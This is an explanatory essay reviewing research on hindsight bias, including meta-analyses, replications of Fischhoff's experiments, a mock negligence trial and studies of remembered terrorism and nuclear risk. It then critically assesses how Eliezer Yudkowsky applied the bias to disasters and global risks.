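In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined the results of 122 studies. They found that the bias occurs under some conditions and that its overall size is small. The correlation between knowing an outcome and the judgment people give was 0.17 (equivalent to a d of about 0.35), so outcome knowledge accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

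The size of the bias varied with how familiar people were with the task and what kind of outcome information they received. It was unusually large for "almanac" questions, which are general-knowledge questions with answers found in a reference book. In a second meta-analysis, Guilbault, Bryant, Brockway and Posavac (2004) found a similar average d of 0.39.

Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people judge the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an average effect of 0.40 for the 608 participants. Salmen and colleagues took their scenarios from the same 1977 paper but asked a different question, and found an effect of 0.36.

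| Source | Material | People or studies | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Study 1 | Fischhoff's Experiment 2 | 890 people | 0.60 |
| Seda and colleagues | Fischhoff's Experiment 2 | 431 people | 0.12 |
| Sanna and colleagues, Experiment 2, ending without a list | Gurkha passage | 39 people | about 0.8, calculated from the averages |
| Chen and colleagues, Study 2 | Results of scientific studies | 608 people | 0.40 |
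| Salmen and colleagues | Results of scientific studies | 90 people | 0.36 |
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | Many kinds | 122 studies | about 0.35, converted from the correlation |

One of the two replications of Experiment 2 found an effect above the meta-analytic averages and the other found one below, so about 0.35 or 0.4 is a better guess for a new study than either result alone. That may still be too high, because journals tend to prefer positive results and failed studies are easily left out of a meta-analysis. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that effects in large replication projects have typically been about half the size of the originals.

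A single average also hides differences between kinds of judgment. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome, as hindsight bias predicts. But they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after it happened than they had before.

Hindsight bias may also be absent where people have assumed it occurs. Advocates of preregistration often argue that researchers who don't write down their predictions will later believe they expected whatever they found. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested this with scientists presenting posters. According to Rubin in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they found no hindsight bias in the scientists' views of their own predictions, and concluded that researchers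 had overestimated how general the bias is.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a similar test on AI language models, using everyday situations instead of the war. When four configurations of recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were told an outcome and instructed to set it aside, they gave it a slightly lower probability, on average, than when they had not been told it. Jhang does not identify the cause.

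Fischhoff takes a more favourable view of the human evidence. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that the bias has been found in a wide variety of experiments and real-world settings. But Fischhoff chose to summarise studies he especially likes, so the review is a poor guide to how often replications fail. He writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time "might help".

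## How did Yudkowsky apply the experiment to global risks, and does his argument hold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, used Fischhoff's experiment to argue that people misjudge disasters and the cost of preventing them. He made the argument in a blog post, *Hindsight bias* (2007), and again in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. The two texts share much of their wording.

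Yudkowsky starts from the claim that a disaster looks more predictable afterwards than it was. The warning that came before it now stands out, so people think prevention would have required only acting on that one warning. They guard against a repeat of the same disaster but keep trusting the beliefs that failed to predict it.

### The price of acting on every warning

Yudkowsky's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a seal called an O-ring lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been signs of trouble with the O-rings, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody knew before the launch which problem would destroy the shuttle. To prevent the disaster, NASA would have had to attend to every warning that seemed as severe as those about the O-rings.

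Suppose 50 warnings looked equally serious, each would have cost $2 million to pursue, and one of them concerned the fault that was going to destroy the shuttle. In hindsight, it seems that $2 million would have saved it. At the time, the only way to be sure of saving it was to pursue all 50 warnings, which would have cost $100 million.

The higher price may still be worth paying. If losing a shuttle and its crew costs $3 billion, spending $100 million to prevent that is a bargain. Yudkowsky accepts in the post that NASA could have adopted such a policy, and argues only that it would have cost far more than fixing the O-rings.

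Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He writes that the intelligence agencies surely had some minor warnings of an al-Qaeda plot, but probably also had minor warnings of mafia activity and of nuclear material for sale. After the attacks, the US aviation authority banned box-cutters from aircraft. He thinks this lesson was too narrow, and that the general lesson is to prepare for disasters nobody has anticipated.

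Roese and Vohs also list fixation on a single cause as a consequence of hindsight bias. But Yudkowsky offers no evidence that the bias caused the box-cutter ban. Officials who knew how unpredictable the attacks had been might still have banned small blades, because such a ban is easy to impose and other attackers may copy a method that has just worked.

Fischhoff had already contrasted narrow and general lessons in 1974. After the prisoner Carl Bowles fled on an overnight pass, the warden's lesson seemed to be to refuse passes to prisoners who were obviously going to escape. Fischhoff thought this useless and drew the broader lesson that nobody can reliably predict what prisoners on leave will do. The state could therefore deny all passes, use statistics to identify risky prisoners, or explain the programme's risks and benefits to the public. Likewise, if the attack on Pearl Harbor was clear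 only in retrospect, the lesson was to spend more on avoiding surprises or being ready for them. Yudkowsky mainly adds an emphasis on how expensive such precautions are.

### Testing one's own beliefs

Yudkowsky also argues that hindsight bias protects bad theories. A theory should be judged by how much probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose an analyst trusts two theories of a financial market equally, and one gives a crash a 10% chance while the other gives it 40%. If the market crashes, by Bayes' rule the analyst's confidence in the first theory should fall from 50% to 20%. If the analyst misremembers the first forecast as 30%, that confidence will fall only to 43%.

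To counter hindsight bias, Yudkowsky proposes writing predictions down in advance. Intelligence analysts could benefit from this, since according to a book from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, they rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events.

Written predictions are less useful for rare disasters. A decade without a disaster has about a 90% chance if the true risk is 1% a year, and still a 60% chance if the risk is 5% a year, so ten quiet years would do little to show which estimate was right. Forecasters also can't write down a probability for a disaster they haven't thought of.

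In the chapter, Yudkowsky connects hindsight bias with what the writer Nassim Taleb calls Black Swans, rare events with enormous effects that people don't expect. He describes an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. On average it loses $10.20 a round, but it has an even chance of going 34 rounds without a loss, so investors can easily mistake it for a safe one.

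Yudkowsky's real example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money. In 1998, the fund lost more than $500 million in one day under market conditions that were almost impossible according to its model. The example fits hindsight bias awkwardly, because people with hindsight bias would have said they saw the conditions coming. The founders instead called them a "10-sigma event", one so far from normal that it should practically never happen. Yudkowsky may mean that the founders had earlier seen past events as more predictable than they were and so became overconfident about the future, but he gives no evidence of how they remembered their forecasts.

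### Mistakes in Yudkowsky's account of the experiment

Both texts attribute the Gurkha experiment to a paper by Fischhoff and Beyth, but that paper is the study of Nixon's trips. A reader of the post noticed the mistake after searching the paper for "Gurkha" and "British" and finding neither. The correct source is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

Yudkowsky also combines two experiments. He writes that researchers asked five groups of students what they would have predicted, and that "in every case" the students told an outcome gave it a substantially higher probability than the others did. The five groups and the result come from Fischhoff's Experiment 1, but the question comes from Experiment 2. When Fischhoff asked that question about the Gurkha war, the groups told an ending gave it a lower probability than the Before group had in two of the four cases.

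Readers of Yudkowsky's account would therefore think that the Gurkha story shows people failing to set an outcome aside, when it was the only one of the four passages on which they nearly succeeded. His general claim still holds, because Experiment 2 found a clear effect across the four passages combined. But he also writes that researchers have tried the obvious variations on this kind of experiment and found the results robust. That is too confident, because replications of Experiment 2 have produced conflicting results.

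### The flood that jurors thought the city should have expected

Yudkowsky's other evidence comes from a mock trial. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski had 76 Stanford undergraduates watch a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. Some acted as planners, deciding whether the city should pay an operator to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. Others acted as jurors, who learned that the city had decided against an operator and that a flood had then damaged a bakery.

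The operator would have cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would have done $1 million of damage. If the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year, planners had to choose the operator and jurors had to hold the city liable. This threshold follows from the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

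| Role | People | Favoured the operator or held the city liable |
|---|---|---|
| Planners, before any flood | 25 | 24% |
| Jurors, after the flood | 26 | 58% |
| Jurors, after the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56% |

Yudkowsky gives 57% for the jurors who received no warning, which is really the figure for both groups of jurors combined.

This study is much closer to his subject than the Gurkha war, because most jurors condemned the city for a choice that most planners had made. However, with the legal threshold at a 10% annual chance of a flood, a modest difference in estimates was enough to reverse the majority. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report for people on each side of the decision imply that planners put the chance at about 9% on average and jurors put it at about 13%. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that some participants may have decided first whether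 to blame the city and then picked a probability to match.

The planners, rather than the jurors, may have misjudged the risk. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that planners might underestimate something that has not yet happened. The testimony was also mixed enough that a reasonable person could have put the risk on either side of 10%. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while another remembered four or five cases in 40 years. Hedden's argument that an outcome is evidence also applies here. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no systematic way of deciding when to treat an outcome as evidence.

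In the warning, the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and also asked them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest the warning may have failed because jurors didn't have to write these alternatives down.

Yudkowsky concludes from this result that judges can't simply instruct juries to avoid hindsight bias. The experiment is too small to establish that. The difference between the two groups of jurors was about two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points, so the warning could have done nothing or could have removed most of the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski cite better support for his conclusion, three earlier studies in which alerting people to the bias did not reduce it.

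Bigus and Georgiou report that later research on negligence is consistent with the main result, and that the bias grows with the severity of the outcome. If that pattern extends to much larger harms, judgments about catastrophes would be especially distorted.

### Remembering the risk of terrorism and nuclear accidents

Fischhoff later studied risk judgments directly. For *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003), he and his colleagues surveyed 973 Americans in November 2001. Respondents estimated the chance of five terror-related events in the next 12 months, such as being injured in an attack. A year later, the researchers surveyed Americans again for *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (2005) and asked them to recall their earlier answers.

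Medical News Today's *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005) reported that people had come to think future attacks less likely than they had in 2001. They also remembered having been more optimistic in 2001 than they really were. Respondents whom the researchers had made angry remembered more optimism, and those made fearful remembered less. Neither reliving these emotions nor an intensive attempt to restore people's earlier perspective reduced the bias. Fischhoff advised people to judge past decisions by consulting historical records instead of relying on memory, which is close to Yudkowsky's remedy.

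Yudkowsky writes about disasters that look obvious after they happen. In this study, the error ran the other way, because no second attack on the scale of 11 September had followed and people forgot how dangerous the world had seemed. A global danger that passes may likewise come to look as if it was never serious. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* similarly reports that people's sense of how close a failed attack came to succeeding fades over time, as does their sense of the risk of similar attacks.

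In *Hindsight-Choice Bias in Combating Terrorism* (2004), Viscusi and Zeckhauser asked people how their estimates of terrorism risk had changed after 11 September. More than half said their estimates had not risen. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call this hindsight bias, because a major attack that had seemed improbable should have raised anyone's estimate. People who showed the bias were less supportive of precautions against terrorism.

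That fits Yudkowsky's claim that people who don't feel surprised learn too little. But the researchers had no record of what respondents had believed before the attacks. Some may also have thought, reasonably, that tighter security had cancelled out any increase in risk.

A study of risk estimates before and after Chernobyl is harder to reconcile with his argument. In *Individual differences in reverse Hindsight bias*, Verplanken and Pieters (1988) asked 212 people how likely nuclear power was to cause many casualties in the Netherlands, two months before the reactor accident of April 1986. Five months after the accident, the same people remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had. The usual bias would have made them remember higher ones. People strongly inclined to think things through did not show this reversal. However, the question was about casualties in the Netherlands,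 so the lower figures may partly reflect that no such disaster had happened there.

Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, also found that unexpected events can reverse the bias. This is a problem for the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, because the disasters that most concern him are among the most surprising.

Later explanations may restore the bias. Von der Beck (2018), in *I knew it all along*, describes evidence that people show no hindsight bias when they cannot make sense of an event. After a disaster, though, investigators and journalists try to explain it. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, cite an earlier study that found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles about disasters but not in those about other events, such as elections. Von der Beck found that reading a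 biased article can increase the reader's bias. So people might be astonished by a disaster at first and consider it foreseeable once they have read about its causes. How long this takes is unclear, since the Dutch respondents still showed the opposite pattern after five months.

### Objections to the argument

Some warnings are stronger than others. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that he might have a "bias-correction bias", a tendency to assume that a bias explains something merely because it could. Another wrote that officials responsible for preventing terrorism had worried about something much like the attacks, and that their superiors had ignored them. Someone replied by asking which 50 other things those officials had worried about.

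That is the right question, but Yudkowsky does not answer it for either disaster. In the invented example, prevention costs $100 million if there are 50 equally serious warnings, but $6 million if there are three. In the Challenger case, the number of equally serious warnings may have been small. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued against it because of the cold. NASA probably did not have 50 objections that specific, and it could have acted on this one by waiting for warmer weather.

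Another reader asked whether the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, had shown hindsight bias in criticising NASA. Yudkowsky replied that Feynman had done his best to describe a general policy that would have prevented all problems that looked equally serious beforehand. Yudkowsky's argument therefore still allows harsh criticism of how NASA, or any organisation, handles warnings, as long as the critic doesn't judge it only by the warning that turned out to matter.

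A more serious problem is that these experiments did not measure whether people underestimate the cost of prevention. Fischhoff asked about probabilities, and Kamin and Rachlinski told participants what the precaution would cost.

Hindsight bias can still make preventing a disaster look less expensive than it was. The average cost of preventing one disaster is the cost of pursuing a warning divided by the chance that the warning is real. If each warning costs $2 million to pursue and one of 50 equally plausible warnings is real, the average is $100 million. In Fischhoff's Experiment 1, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. The same change here would raise the apparent chance from 2% to just under 4% and lower the apparent cost to about $52 million. The cost would look like $2 million only if people thought the disaster had been certain, and very few of Fischhoff's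 students thought that about the ending they had read.

So the experiment gives some support to the claim that people underestimate the cost of prevention, but not to Yudkowsky's claim that they "vastly" underestimate it. The effect could be larger for rare disasters, since Fischhoff tested no ending to which the Before group gave a probability below 6.3%. People may also forget the other 49 warnings, which would be a much bigger mistake than overestimating one probability. This is plausible because Fischhoff found that the reported ending changed which facts seemed relevant, but his passage did not contain warnings of different disasters.

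The argument applies to human extinction only indirectly, because nobody would be left to look back on it. Any hindsight bias must come from smaller disasters or from dangers that people survived. Yudkowsky notes in the chapter that humanity has never encountered an extinction event, and that people tend to treat the hazards they have experienced as an upper limit. People on flood plains, for example, prepare for floods of the size they remember. Hindsight bias could make this worse. If past disasters all seem to have come with clear warning, people may expect the same of an extinction risk, with enough time for a cheap solution. None of these studies tested whether people expect this.
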